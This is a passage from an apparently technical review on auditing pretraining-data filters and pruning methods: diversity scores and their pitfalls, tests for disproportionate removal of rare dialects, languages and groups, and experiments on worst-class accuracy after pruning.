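The experiment is good evidence that a filter can leave out useful rare text that another method would have kept. It is weaker evidence that filtering removes code from the web, since most of the filters led to better code predictions than no filter.

### Where the scores mislead

Spam and garbled text can raise a similarity-based score because they resemble nothing else. Suppose a sample of 10,000 pages consists of 100 equally sized groups that share nothing with each other, so its Vendi score is 100. If 1% of the pages are replaced with garbled ones, each unlike every other page, the score rises to 106 at order 1 and to 120 at order 0.5. The lower order is more sensitive to rare items, and therefore also to junk. A filter that removed only the garbled pages would appear to have reduced diversity. Friedman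 and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality. Leverage has the same weakness, though Ma and colleagues cleaned their data beforehand, which presumably helped.

Real junk may behave differently, since an embedding model could place all garbled pages close together. An auditor can test this by adding a few hundred known spam pages to a clean sample and recalculating the score.

A second problem is that the embedding model may ignore the kind of variety being measured. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered those topics, or the number of broader fields represented, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Six measures did well at all three tasks on artificial vectors, but none did on real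 sentences. The average rank correlation on real sentences was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for the best measure, graph entropy, which uses a network built from the embeddings. Flaws in the test data may explain some of the drop, since about 18% of the sentences they checked weren't about their assigned topic.

When Su and colleagues used embeddings designed to capture style, the measures could no longer track topics. For dialects, embeddings that capture topic but miss dialect are a bigger problem. To test for this, an auditor can translate Scots pages into standard English and measure the similarity between the embeddings of each page and its translation. If the similarity is close to 1, a filter could remove all the Scots and barely change the variety score, as long as pages on the same subjects remained.

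Comparing several embedding models helps only if they differ in what they capture. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) recalculated its Vendi scores with five models and reached the same main conclusions. But all five are general-purpose models, so their agreement is weak evidence about style. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) is a better example because the measures it specified in advance included style embeddings and overlap in wording.

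Su and colleagues also advise against the most common measure, the average distance between pairs. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) shows the problem using 16 points in a square. Putting four points in each corner gives an average distance of 0.91, while spreading them more evenly gives 0.71. A filter that kept the extreme opinions on a question and dropped the moderate ones could therefore increase the average distance.

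The Vendi score can also fall when variety increases, or rise when it decreases. Mironov and Prokhorenkova place three vectors on a circle and move the third further from both of the others, and the score falls from 1.941 to 1.916. The first and third vectors were already more than a right angle apart, so the move brings them closer to lying along a single line, and the eigenvalues stay the same when a vector is replaced by its opposite. Text embeddings seldom point in such different directions, so this case may be uncommon. In another example, turning one item into a duplicate of its neighbor raises the order-2 score from 1.76 to 1.79, because the item also moves away from the third item.

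Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for a diversity measure. The score should rise when items move apart, a duplicate should add less than any new item, and small changes in distance should not make the score jump. None of the existing measures they examine meets all three. They construct two that do, but both take too long to calculate on real data.

### Sample size and rare items

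In general, the time needed to calculate the Vendi score is proportional to *n*³, where *n* is the sample size, so doubling the sample makes the calculation take eight times as long. With cosine similarity, the score can be calculated from a *d* × *d* matrix, where *d* is the number of features per item, and the time grows only in proportion to *n*. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) reports that researchers often use fewer than 10,000 items because of the computation required. It found that such samples are large enough when the similarity function uses a limited number of features, as cosine similarity does. With a Gaussian function, which has no such limit, the score did not settle. A simple check is to double the sample and see whether the score changes.

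A stable score can still fail to reflect the tail. A random sample of 10,000 documents from Ma and colleagues' pool would contain, on average, less than one of the code documents. A larger sample might not help either. Suppose a sample has 100 equally common groups, plus one group that is dissimilar to all of them and makes up 0.01% of the data. Removing that group lowers the score by 0.06% at order 1 and 0.2% at order 0.5, and random variation between samples could easily hide changes that small.

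Planting rare items shows how small a loss a measure can detect:

1. Collect a few hundred pages of a known rare kind, such as diaries in Scots, and a background sample of 10,000 ordinary pages.
2. Replace 1% of the background with the rare pages and calculate the score.
3. Take the rare pages out, put the same number of ordinary pages in their place, and calculate the score again.
4. Swap the same number of ordinary pages for other ordinary pages many times, to see how much the score changes by chance.
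5. Repeat with smaller shares of rare pages until the change in step 3 is no larger than the changes in step 4.

The smallest share that produces a clear change is the detection limit for that kind of page, embedding model and order. If the limit is 0.5% and Scots makes up 0.01% of the data, an unchanged score is no evidence that the filter kept the Scots pages. The auditor could instead search the raw data for Scots pages and compare the score of the ones the filter kept with the score of a random subset of the same size.

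### Scoring the kept and removed data separately

Like a Hill number, a Vendi score doesn't show whether the contents have changed. Scoring equal-sized samples of the kept and removed data, and then the two samples together, gives a measure of the difference:

difference = combined score / √(kept score × removed score).

At order 1, this ratio is 1 if the two samples have the same mix of content. It is 2 if they have nothing in common, which follows from a rule that Friedman and Dieng prove for combining dissimilar collections. For example, if the kept data scores 80, the removed data 125 and the combination 150, the ratio is 1.5. Two random samples of the same data will usually give a little more than 1, so the auditor should calculate that baseline too.

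In this example, the removed data is more varied than the kept data, but the extra variety could be unusual opinions or garbled text. To help find out which, the auditor calculates each removed page's leverage relative to the kept data, then reads the pages with the highest values, since these differ most from the data that will be used to train the model.

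## Testing whether rare groups are removed more often

If filtering removes a larger fraction of pages from already rare categories than from common ones, the tail shrinks more than it would in a random subset. Hong and colleagues named this pattern "exclusion amplification" in 2024.

An auditor can test for exclusion amplification, the disproportionate removal of rare categories, by plotting each category's relative retention against its share of the raw data. Shares in the tail can differ by factors of thousands, so both axes should be logarithmic. If retention doesn't depend on how common a category is, the points scatter around a flat line. An upward slope means exclusion amplification, and a downward slope means the filter favors rare categories.

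### What the slope does to the tail

A straight line with slope *b* on this plot means that relative retention is proportional to *p*^*b*, where *p* is the category's raw share. The new share is the old share times relative retention, so it is proportional to

*p* × *p*^*b* = *p*^(1 + *b*).

Many kinds of category, including words and websites, roughly follow a Zipf distribution, in which the *n*th most common category has a share proportional to *n*^(−*s*). Substituting this for *p* gives

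new share ∝ *n*^(−*s*(1 + *b*)).

The filtered data therefore also follows a Zipf distribution, but with exponent *s*(1 + *b*) instead of *s*. If *b* is above zero, shares fall off faster and the tail gets thinner.

Suppose there are 10,000 categories, *s* is 1 and *b* is 0.2. A category ten times rarer than another then has a retention 63% as high. This difference is enough to reduce the rarest 9,000 categories from 23.5% of the data to 9.7%. After three such filters in a row, they would make up only 0.4%.

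Real filters won't follow the formula exactly, and leaving out categories with no surviving pages because the logarithm of zero is undefined can hide an upward slope. Those categories had the worst losses. A logistic regression can include them by using the logarithm of each category's share to predict whether each of its pages survives.

The other mistake occurs when the auditor labels separate samples of the raw and filtered data. If the raw sample happens to contain too many pages from a category, that category looks both more common and worse retained than it is, which tilts the line downward. The auditor can avoid this by splitting the raw sample in two, using one half to calculate the shares on the horizontal axis and the other to calculate retention.

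A few broad categories can't show whether rare groups are removed more often either. For the 24 topics in Wettig and colleagues' table, the slope for DCLM-fasttext is 0.06, with a standard error of 0.22. For FineWeb-Edu, it is −0.24 without adult content, whose share rounds to zero after filtering, and at least 0.31 with it, so the sign depends on a single topic. The most common topic is only about seven times as common as the rarest, so the table provides little evidence about the tail.

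### Captions and faces under image filters

Hong and colleagues' audit covered 12.8 million image-caption pairs from CommonPool, a public research dataset. They scored each pair with CLIP and kept the top 30%, as the dataset's developers had done. They also ran language-detection software on 100,000 random captions. English captions made up 35.5% of this sample and passed the filter 48% of the time, a relative retention of 1.6. At that rate, English would make up about 57% of the filtered data, and captions in all other languages combined would pass about 20% of the time.

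Among languages with at least 100 captions in the sample, the more common ones passed significantly more often (p < 0.001). This is the clearest published case of exclusion amplification, but rarity may not be the cause. CLIP learned from English captions, and after English, the languages with the highest pass rates were Western European ones such as Spanish, Dutch and French. A version of CLIP trained on Finnish captions would presumably favor Finnish, no matter how rare it is on the web.

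Captions with LGBTQ keywords passed less often than captions with other identity words. Captions containing "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate. Because these are English words, the 48% rate for English captions is a fairer comparison.

Among images of faces, by contrast, filtering removed women more often than men. Amazon's face-recognition software found about 11,000 images with exactly one face in a sample of 100,000. By the software's labels, women made up 41.3% of these faces before filtering and 37.9% afterward. A second method, based on CLIP's representation of faces, found a smaller gap, with pass rates of 27.6% for men and 24.9% for women.

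Race doesn't fit the pattern. The second method labeled about two-thirds of the faces White, but those passed less often than the much rarer faces it labeled Black or Latino. Faces it labeled Asian passed least often. The type of website doesn't fit the pattern either. Stock photo sites supplied fewer images than shops or personal blogs did, yet their pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the next category's.

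*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audits a different kind of image filter, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which estimates how attractive people would find a picture. At a cut-off of 6.5, the filter was more likely to keep images whose captions mention women, Hindus or Christians, and less likely to keep those whose captions mention men, Jews, Muslims or LGBTQ+ people. Men are not a small group, so group size can't explain all of these results.

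### Word lists and dialects

Some filters aim to remove offensive text rather than bad writing. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines C4, a web corpus whose developers dropped every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The paper sorts pages by dialect with a classifier trained on Twitter posts. The raw shares in the table below are calculated from the published removal rates and the shares after filtering.

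| Dialect label | Raw share | Removed | Relative retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned English | 97.7% | 6.2% | 1.00 |
| Other | 2.1% | 7.2% | 0.99 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 0.12% | 32% | 0.73 |
| African American English | 0.11% | 42% | 0.62 |

The two rarest dialects lost by far the most, but a line through the four points has a slope of only about 0.06. At that slope, if one category is ten times rarer than another, the fraction of its pages that is kept is 87% as large. The slope is small because the dialects' frequencies span a factor of almost 900. The line also fits badly because the "other" category is rare but lost hardly more than White-aligned English. The losses probably depend on how often each group's pages contain a listed word.

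The list also removed many pages that were not obscene. Only 31% of a sample of excluded pages fell into clusters that were largely sexual, and other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. The list was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a small hand check of excluded pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, so most were the kind of page the list was meant to catch.

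More recent filters use models instead of word lists. In 2025, Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web pages in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American Language pages lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers trained with Wikipedia among their good examples, which is surprising because White Mainstream English is the variety found on Wikipedia. The African American Language pages were also about a third shorter on average, which may explain part of the difference in scores.

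Their counts also allow a rough comparison between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of it. Their classifier labeled about 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb as African American Language, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. That is a relative retention of about 0.03, far lower than under C4's word list. But the classifier often mistakes lists of search terms for the dialect, and an educational filter would discard such lists in any dialect, so the true loss could be much smaller.

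### Who loses mentions to harm filters and quality filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight kinds of strategy for removing harmful text, including word lists, toxicity classifiers and website blacklists. Developers of newer models tend to disclose less about their filters. The reports on ten models or model families, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mention no such filtering, so outsiders can't audit it.

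They then tested seven filters on pages from an August 2024 crawl. They linked the names on each page to Wikidata to get the gender and origin of the people mentioned, which covered about 128,000 mentions per sample. "Post-colonial" in the next table covers people from formerly colonized countries and minorities such as African Americans. The last three columns give the share of mentions removed by the C4 word list and by two quality classifiers, one trained to prefer Wikipedia and the other to prefer pages that Reddit users had linked to.

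| Group | Share of mentions | Word list | Wikipedia classifier | Reddit-links classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western men | 66.6% | 2.3% | 15.1% | 44.6% |
| Western women | 17.3% | 4.2% | 12.7% | 33.1% |
| Post-colonial men | 11.9% | 1.6% | 17.2% | 42.6% |
| Post-colonial women | 4.1% | 3.0% | 11.2% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that women suffer most from filtering, which is true of the word lists and toxicity classifiers. But the effect is small, with the C4 word list lowering women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. Some of the removals are also intended, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed was pornographic actor.

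The quality classifiers remove far more text, and both remove more mentions of men than of women. The Reddit-links classifier raises women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 24.7%. Both classifiers keep a larger share of the mentions of post-colonial women, the rarest of the four groups, than of Western men, which is the opposite of exclusion amplification. These figures describe the people mentioned on the pages, not the pages' authors.

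### Occupations, regions and schools

In 2024, Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on one page from each of 10.3 million websites. Four were classifiers trained to recognize different mixtures of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia. One was a perplexity filter, and another was a set of hand-written rules from DeepMind's Gopher model. The other four were language detectors, which developers use to discard pages that aren't in English.

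Under the Gopher rules, removal rates varied most by subject and occupation and least by region.

| Grouping | Lowest removal rate | Highest removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Topic cluster | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Occupation or role | Counsellor, 16% | Jewelry designer, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

The researchers read 20 random pages from heavily filtered clusters such as women's fashion and online stores. Low-scoring pages were often lists of product names or specifications, whose original content had probably been mostly pictures. Removing these pages does little harm to a model that reads only text. Central Asia, which supplies very few of the websites, had the same 26% removal rate as Northern Europe.

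The classifiers' scores reflected their training examples. When Lucy and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages using a copy of GPT-3's filter, home inspectors lost 33% of their pages and real estate agents lost 23%. When they kept only the top 10%, reporters who call themselves "correspondent" kept 38% of their pages. Among roles that scored well on a filter, pages that used more of the role's vocabulary tended to score even higher, which suggests that subject matter affects the score.

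Two of their results are evidence against the idea that filters favor the powerful. Every filter removed a smaller share of pages from individuals, who run only about a quarter of the sites, than from organizations. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organizations'. Countries' filter scores were also not significantly related to their gross domestic product.

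The two audits from 2024 had opposite results for occupational prestige. Lucy and colleagues found that the classifiers and the perplexity filter gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious jobs. Hong and colleagues found that CLIP was slightly more likely to reject captions mentioning prestigious or well-paid jobs. Both relationships were statistically significant but weak. The first study looked at the jobs of the people who wrote the pages, while the second looked at the jobs named in captions. CLIP may reject captions about some jobs more often because those jobs are harder to recognize in a photograph, as an actuary is compared with a firefighter.

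In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) looked for effects of wealth and education within a single kind of writing. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter and scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. A newspaper's average score was higher where homes cost more (a correlation of 0.27) and where more adults had degrees (0.30), and lower in rural counties (−0.30).

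These features overlap, so the researchers put them into one regression covering 968 schools. With the other features held constant, a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 100, than one in an entirely urban county. A doubling of home values added 1 point. Together, the features explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Still, the differences are all in the same direction, and a strict cut-off would magnify them.

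### Literature and political viewpoint

Gururangan and colleagues used the same GPT-3 filter to score books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Poetry and drama scored below nonfiction and novels, and also below a collection of mostly self-published fiction. A poem has short lines, odd word order and little resemblance to a news article, so a classifier that works on short word sequences cannot recognize that it is good. Nobody seems to have repeated this test on FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-fasttext, and Wettig and colleagues' figures for creative writing don't separate poems from stories.

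Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) provide the best recent figures on political viewpoint in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They used two language models to label documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The datasets they labeled include two used to train Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of the training used Dolma 3, a broad web collection, and the final part used Dolmino 3, a smaller, more heavily filtered mixture.

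| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |

If Dolmino 3 were simply a filtered copy of Dolma 3, left-leaning text would have a relative retention of 0.80 and right-leaning text 0.85. Both make up a smaller share of Dolmino 3, though the share of right-leaning text, the rarer of the two, falls slightly less. But the two datasets are separate mixtures, so filtering may not have caused the change. The labels are also imperfect, since the models identified 75% of the right-leaning examples in news articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

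Two labels are also far too few to reveal a tail. An essay arguing that people have no right to take honey from bees would probably count as neutral or left-leaning, and removing it would hardly change either row. School newspapers in counties that voted more Republican in 2016 got lower scores from the GPT-3 filter (a correlation of −0.33). But those counties also tend to be rural, and the correlation is based on each newspaper's location rather than the views in its articles.

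### Confounding by topic, length and language

A group can lose more pages than average even if the filter has no preference about the group. Suppose a filter keeps 5% of product lists and 20% of all other pages, wherever they come from. If product lists make up 30% of the pages from one region and 5% of those from another, the filter keeps

0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 20% = 15.5%

of the first region's pages and

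0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 20% = 19.25%

of the second's. The first region's retention is about a fifth lower, entirely because of its mix of pages. Here the type of page is a confounder, something related to both the group and the filter's decision. To remove its effect, the auditor can compare the regions separately for each type of page, or average the results using the same mix of types for both. Either way, the gap disappears.

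In Lucy and colleagues' data, too, a language detector called CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. But 29.2% of the East Asian websites were in a single topic cluster, about equipment, that the filters tended to score low. Many pages also included paragraphs in another language, which lowered their English scores. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the gap between Western and other countries shrank, and some non-Western regions had high pass rates.

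A text's length and subject can affect its score more than any of its other features. In a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces from the school newspapers, doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points. Writing about Donald Trump and the presidential election instead of food raised it by 35, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. Gururangan and colleagues also scored 12,100 essays from an English-language exam. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. A model based mainly on which question the student had answered explained 71% of the variation in the filter's scores. A question about advertising raised scores by 67 points compared with the reference question.

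Format is another likely confounder. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that DCLM-fasttext may have learned to classify news articles as bad because they don't look like the questions and answers among its good examples. If so, any region or viewpoint that appears mainly in news reports would make up a smaller share of the data after filtering.

Regression can handle several confounders at once. For the slope test, let *r* be a page's chance of surviving and fit

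log(*r* / (1 − *r*)) = *a* + *b* log *p* + *c* log(length) + format effect + language effect,

where *p* is still the raw share of the page's category. When the keep rate is low, *b* is close to the slope defined earlier, now with length, format and language held constant. If the categories are dialects or regions, the auditor can add a topic effect too. If they are topics, a topic effect would absorb the very differences that the test is about. The uncertainty in *b* also depends mainly on the number of categories. A million pages in four dialects still give only four values of *p*.

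Lucy and colleagues ran a similar regression for nine of their filters, with scores as the outcome instead of survival. Topic often had the strongest effects, especially for the quality classifiers. Even with topic and length held constant, Asian websites got the lowest scores of any continent's from all four language detectors. So the mix of topics explains part, but not all, of the gap for Asian websites.

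Matching needs fewer assumptions. The auditor pairs each page from the rare group with a page from the common group that has the same topic, format and language and a similar length, then runs the filter on both. Only pairs in which the filter keeps exactly one page are informative. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, the filter keeps only the rare group's page in 60 and only the common group's page in 90. If the filter had no preference between the groups, the two numbers would be about equal, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than 2% of the time. But unusual pages may have no match. A beekeeper's diary in Scots would probably be left out of the comparison, although it is the sort of page the auditor is worried about.

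An experiment can hold content constant. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a model rewrite pages in Wikipedia's style and compared each page with its rewrite, so differences in topic could not explain the rewrites' higher scores. An auditor could test dialect the same way, by translating standard English pages into Scots and scoring both versions. The translations would have to be good, or the test would measure the filter's response to clumsy writing.

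Whether to adjust depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know how much Scots remains in the training data should use the unadjusted retention, because a dropped Scots page is missing whether the filter dropped it for its length or its dialect. Adjustment helps developers repair the filter. If short pages are the problem, they can change how the filter treats length, but if the dialect itself lowers the score, the classifier needs different training examples. Adjusting for too much can also hide a real disparity. If Scots speakers write mostly diaries and the filter gives diaries low scores, a regression that holds format constant may show no effect of dialect, even though the filter has removed the Scots pages.

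## When pruning lowers accuracy on rare classes

An audit can show that a filter removed most of a rare category, but not whether the model performs worse on that category as a result. To find out, researchers have to train one model on all the data and another on the data the filter kept, then test both on the category. The most controlled experiments on removing training examples, which researchers in this field call "data pruning", use labeled images, because every image belongs to a known class and the datasets are small enough to train on many times. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes with 5,000 training images each, CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 500 each, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 each.

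### What pruning scores discard

Most pruning methods train a preliminary model on the whole dataset and score each image by how the model handled it. They usually drop the images that look easy, on the theory that a model learns little from them.

| Score | What it measures | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | How often the model learns an image and later gets it wrong | Images the model learns once and for good |
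| EL2N | The size of the model's error early in training | Images it already gets right with confidence |
| GraNd | How strongly an image pulls on the model's parameters early in training | Images that would hardly change the model |
| Dynamic Uncertainty | How much the probability of the correct class fluctuates during training | Images the model gets steadily right or steadily wrong |
| Prototype distance | Distance from the nearest cluster center | The most typical images |
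| Memorization | How much training on an image improves the model's answer on that image | Images the model can get right without seeing them |

EL2N is the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is 100% for the correct class and 0% for every other class. If the model gives the correct class 90% and one other class 10%, the score is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14. If the probabilities are 20% and 80% instead, the score is 1.13.

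Like preference-based filters, these methods normally apply one cut-off to individual items, so they don't control how much of each class survives.

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analyzed a simple linear classifier and found that whether to keep easy or hard examples depends on how much data there is before pruning. Easy examples are more useful when data is scarce because they show roughly where the boundary between two classes lies, but they become redundant when data is plentiful, and hard examples then add the missing detail. A neural network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

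On ImageNet, pruning by memorization score was only slightly better than pruning at random. A model trained on the 80% of images with the highest scores had the correct class among its top five guesses 90.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for a random 80% and 90.8% for the full dataset. Pruning with any of the scores that Sorscher and colleagues tested also made the class sizes less equal, which lowered accuracy, so the researchers partly rebalanced the classes in every ImageNet experiment. With this rebalancing, a preliminary check found no substantial difference in how pruning affected individual classes.

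### A good average can hide a failed class

In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) looked at individual classes much more closely. They tested Forgetting, EL2N, GraNd, Dynamic Uncertainty, random pruning and CoreSet, which picks images to cover the whole range of the data. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and the smaller TinyImageNet. Besides average accuracy, they measured worst-class accuracy, the accuracy gap between the best and worst classes, and the standard deviation of accuracy across classes.

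Dynamic Uncertainty had arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but did very badly on all three robustness measures. At a keep rate of 10%, it removed entire classes of CIFAR-100. It pruned most heavily from the classes on which a model trained on the full data was least accurate, probably because an image that the model always gets wrong has a steady score and is therefore treated as uninformative. Such losses barely change the average, which falls by only 0.36 percentage points if accuracy on one of 100 classes drops from 36% to zero.

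The next table gives average and worst-class accuracy for some of the other methods. "Class quotas" is the remedy Vysogorets and colleagues propose, and random pruning is the random-subset control.

| Method | Keep rate | CIFAR-100 average | CIFAR-100 worst class | TinyImageNet average | TinyImageNet worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 100% | 70.0% | 35.8% | 61.6% | 17.8% |
| Random | 50% | 64.8% | 30.1% | 53.6% | 10.0% |
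| Forgetting | 50% | 65.2% | 34.0% | 48.1% | 9.5% |
| GraNd | 50% | 58.5% | 31.7% | 48.7% | 12.4% |
| Class quotas | 50% | 63.7% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 20.0% |
| Random | 30% | 59.1% | 24.7% | 47.8% | 8.7% |
| Forgetting | 30% | 56.1% | 26.3% | 25.9% | 1.0% |
| GraNd | 30% | 40.4% | 12.3% | 30.4% | 1.0% |
| Class quotas | 30% | 57.2% | 34.3% | 45.8% | 16.2% |

At a keep rate of 50%, accuracy on the worst class was about the same under Forgetting and GraNd as under random pruning, or slightly higher, so most of its decline came from having less data. At 30%, GraNd lowered worst-class accuracy far more than random pruning did on both datasets.

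Small differences in the worst-class columns may be noise. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, and Vysogorets and colleagues set half of them aside for validation, so each class accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points. All these datasets start with equal class sizes, so the worst class is hard to classify rather than rare, although pruning can make it rare.

### Why the class mix matters

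To explain the results, Vysogorets and colleagues analyze two equally common classes of points on a line. Both are normally distributed. The easy class has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the hard class has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier assigns every point above a threshold *t* to the hard class. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, the error rates are

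easy class: Φ((−1 − *t*) / 0.5)

hard class: Φ(*t* − 1).

The threshold with the lowest average error is −0.17, where the classifier misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class. Moving the threshold to −0.33 makes both error rates 9.1%, which is the lowest possible value for the higher of the two. The average error rises only from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

A model that minimizes average error will arrive at −0.33 if its training data contains the classes in proportion to their standard deviations, which here means two points from the hard class for every one from the easy class. To keep half the data, a developer would therefore keep a third of the easy class and two-thirds of the hard class.

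The developer also has to pick the points within each class at random. Suppose the developer instead uses a prototype score to drop every point within 0.5 of its class mean. This removes 68% of the easy class and 38% of the hard class, leaving nearly two hard points for every easy one. Yet the best threshold is still −0.17, because all the removed points were far from the boundary and any threshold near it misclassifies the same points as before.

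The remedy, DRoP, applies this idea to real datasets. Nobody knows the equivalent of the standard deviations in a neural network, so DRoP uses each class's error rate on held-out images instead. If the overall keep rate is *k*, the retention of a class is

*r* = *k* × (class error rate / average error rate).

Suppose two equally large classes have error rates of 10% and 30%. At a keep rate of 50%, DRoP keeps a random 25% of the easier class and a random 75% of the harder one. At a keep rate of 80%, the harder class's quota would be 120%, so DRoP keeps the whole class and 60% of the easier one.

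Halving CIFAR-100 this way raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 45.3% but lowered average accuracy by 6.3 points. The tradeoff was much worse on TinyImageNet, where worst-class accuracy rose by 2.2 points and average accuracy fell by 10.3. Quotas also didn't reliably help when GraNd selected the images within each class. With half of CIFAR-100 kept, worst-class accuracy was 30.1% with quotas and 31.7% without them. Taking only the class proportions from GraNd or Forgetting and then choosing images at random often worked better than the original method, as the analysis of the two classes would suggest.

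### RCAP and the limits of fixed quotas

DRoP discards images permanently, whereas *RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) chooses a new subset for every pass through the data, so an image left out of one pass can return in the next. RCAP selects more images from classes with a high total loss, a measure of the model's error. Within each class, it draws images with probability proportional to e^(loss/β), where a smaller β favors high-loss images more strongly. It also caps the loss, because an image that the model keeps getting badly wrong may be mislabeled.

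Hassan and colleagues added three datasets with unequal classes. Waterbirds has images of land birds and water birds, CelebA has photos of celebrities with and without blond hair, and iNaturalist has 13 broad groups of living things, with 381 to 196,613 images per group. The table shows worst-group accuracy at a keep rate of 10%. "Quotas" is the fixed-quota method of Vysogorets and colleagues (MetriQ in this comparison), and "random" draws a new random subset for each pass.

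| Dataset | Full data | Quotas | Random | RCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 71.3% | 80.5% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.0% | 11.0% | 35.3% | 48.3% |
| ImageNet | 20.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 26.0% |
| Waterbirds | 90.3% | 79.1% | 89.0% | 91.2% |
| CelebA | 90.1% | 89.4% | 84.3% | 91.2% |
| iNaturalist | 69.7% | 65.1% | 0.7% | 68.5% |

The iNaturalist results are the closest match to the rare-category problem. With random subsets, the model got almost everything in its worst group wrong, although its average across the groups was still 70.3%. It probably saw too few images from the smallest groups during its shortened training. Permanent loss of images can't be the reason, because random selection without replacement eventually covers the whole dataset. RCAP nearly matched training on the full data but stayed slightly below it at every pruning rate.

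RCAP's apparent gain on ImageNet is weaker evidence. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so the difference between 20.7% and 26.0% amounts to fewer than three images. Hassan and colleagues attribute the gain to unequal class sizes, but ImageNet's classes are nearly equal.

The two studies also got different results with fixed quotas. Vysogorets and colleagues found that quotas with random selection improved on the full dataset in every combination of model and dataset. In the newer tests, quotas at a 50% keep rate gave a worst-class accuracy of 54.0% on CIFAR-100, just below the full dataset's 55.0%, and zero on ImageNet. On CelebA, quotas beat the full dataset, 91.7% to 90.1%. The two studies used different models, and the newer ImageNet test trained only a small classifier on top of an existing vision model. Quotas seem useful for correcting unequal classes, but a developer can't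 count on them to make half a dataset outperform the full one.

### Why a single rare example can matter

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical reason to expect harm from losing rare examples. The argument has five premises:

1. Each class is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles, and a large share of the data belongs to rare ones.
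2. A model often can't classify a subpopulation correctly until it has seen an example from it. One example noticeably improves its accuracy on the rest.
3. In a dataset of *n* examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. If the other data doesn't reveal the label of such an example, the model can get it right only by memorizing it.
4. Some of these single examples come from subpopulations with a frequency of about 1/*n*, which are likely to turn up again. Others are outliers that almost never will. The model can't tell which are which from one example.
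5. Subpopulations with a frequency of about 1/*n* make up a substantial share of the whole.

It follows that a model has to memorize the single examples, including the useless ones, to come close to the best possible accuracy. Feldman proves that

extra error ≥ τ × (number of single examples the model gets wrong),

where τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears once in the data:

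τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(*n* − 1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(*n* − 1)].

Here E is the average over subpopulations and α is a subpopulation's frequency. Good–Turing methods estimate the same quantity with the formula 2*f*₂/(*f*₁*n*). In the earlier example, 2,000 categories were seen once (*f*₁) and 500 were seen twice (*f*₂), so the estimate is 0.5/*n*.

For 50,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies and *n* = 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. If the model guesses among ten equally common classes on all of these examples, it gets 90% of them wrong. This adds 0.47 × 17% × 90%, or about 7 percentage points, to the 15% error of the best possible model. The extra error almost disappears if no subpopulation has a frequency anywhere near 1/*n*.

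The bound applies to any learning procedure, including one that first discards data. Filtering out the only example of a subpopulation therefore has the same effect as failing to memorize it. The fourth premise may not hold for every filter, though. A language model that recognizes garbled text uses outside knowledge, which could help it separate worthless outliers from useful rare pages.

The proofs also assume that most labels are correct and that examples from one subpopulation reveal little about the others. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that it is unclear how far the settings of such proofs extend to typical datasets.

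### Testing the memorization argument

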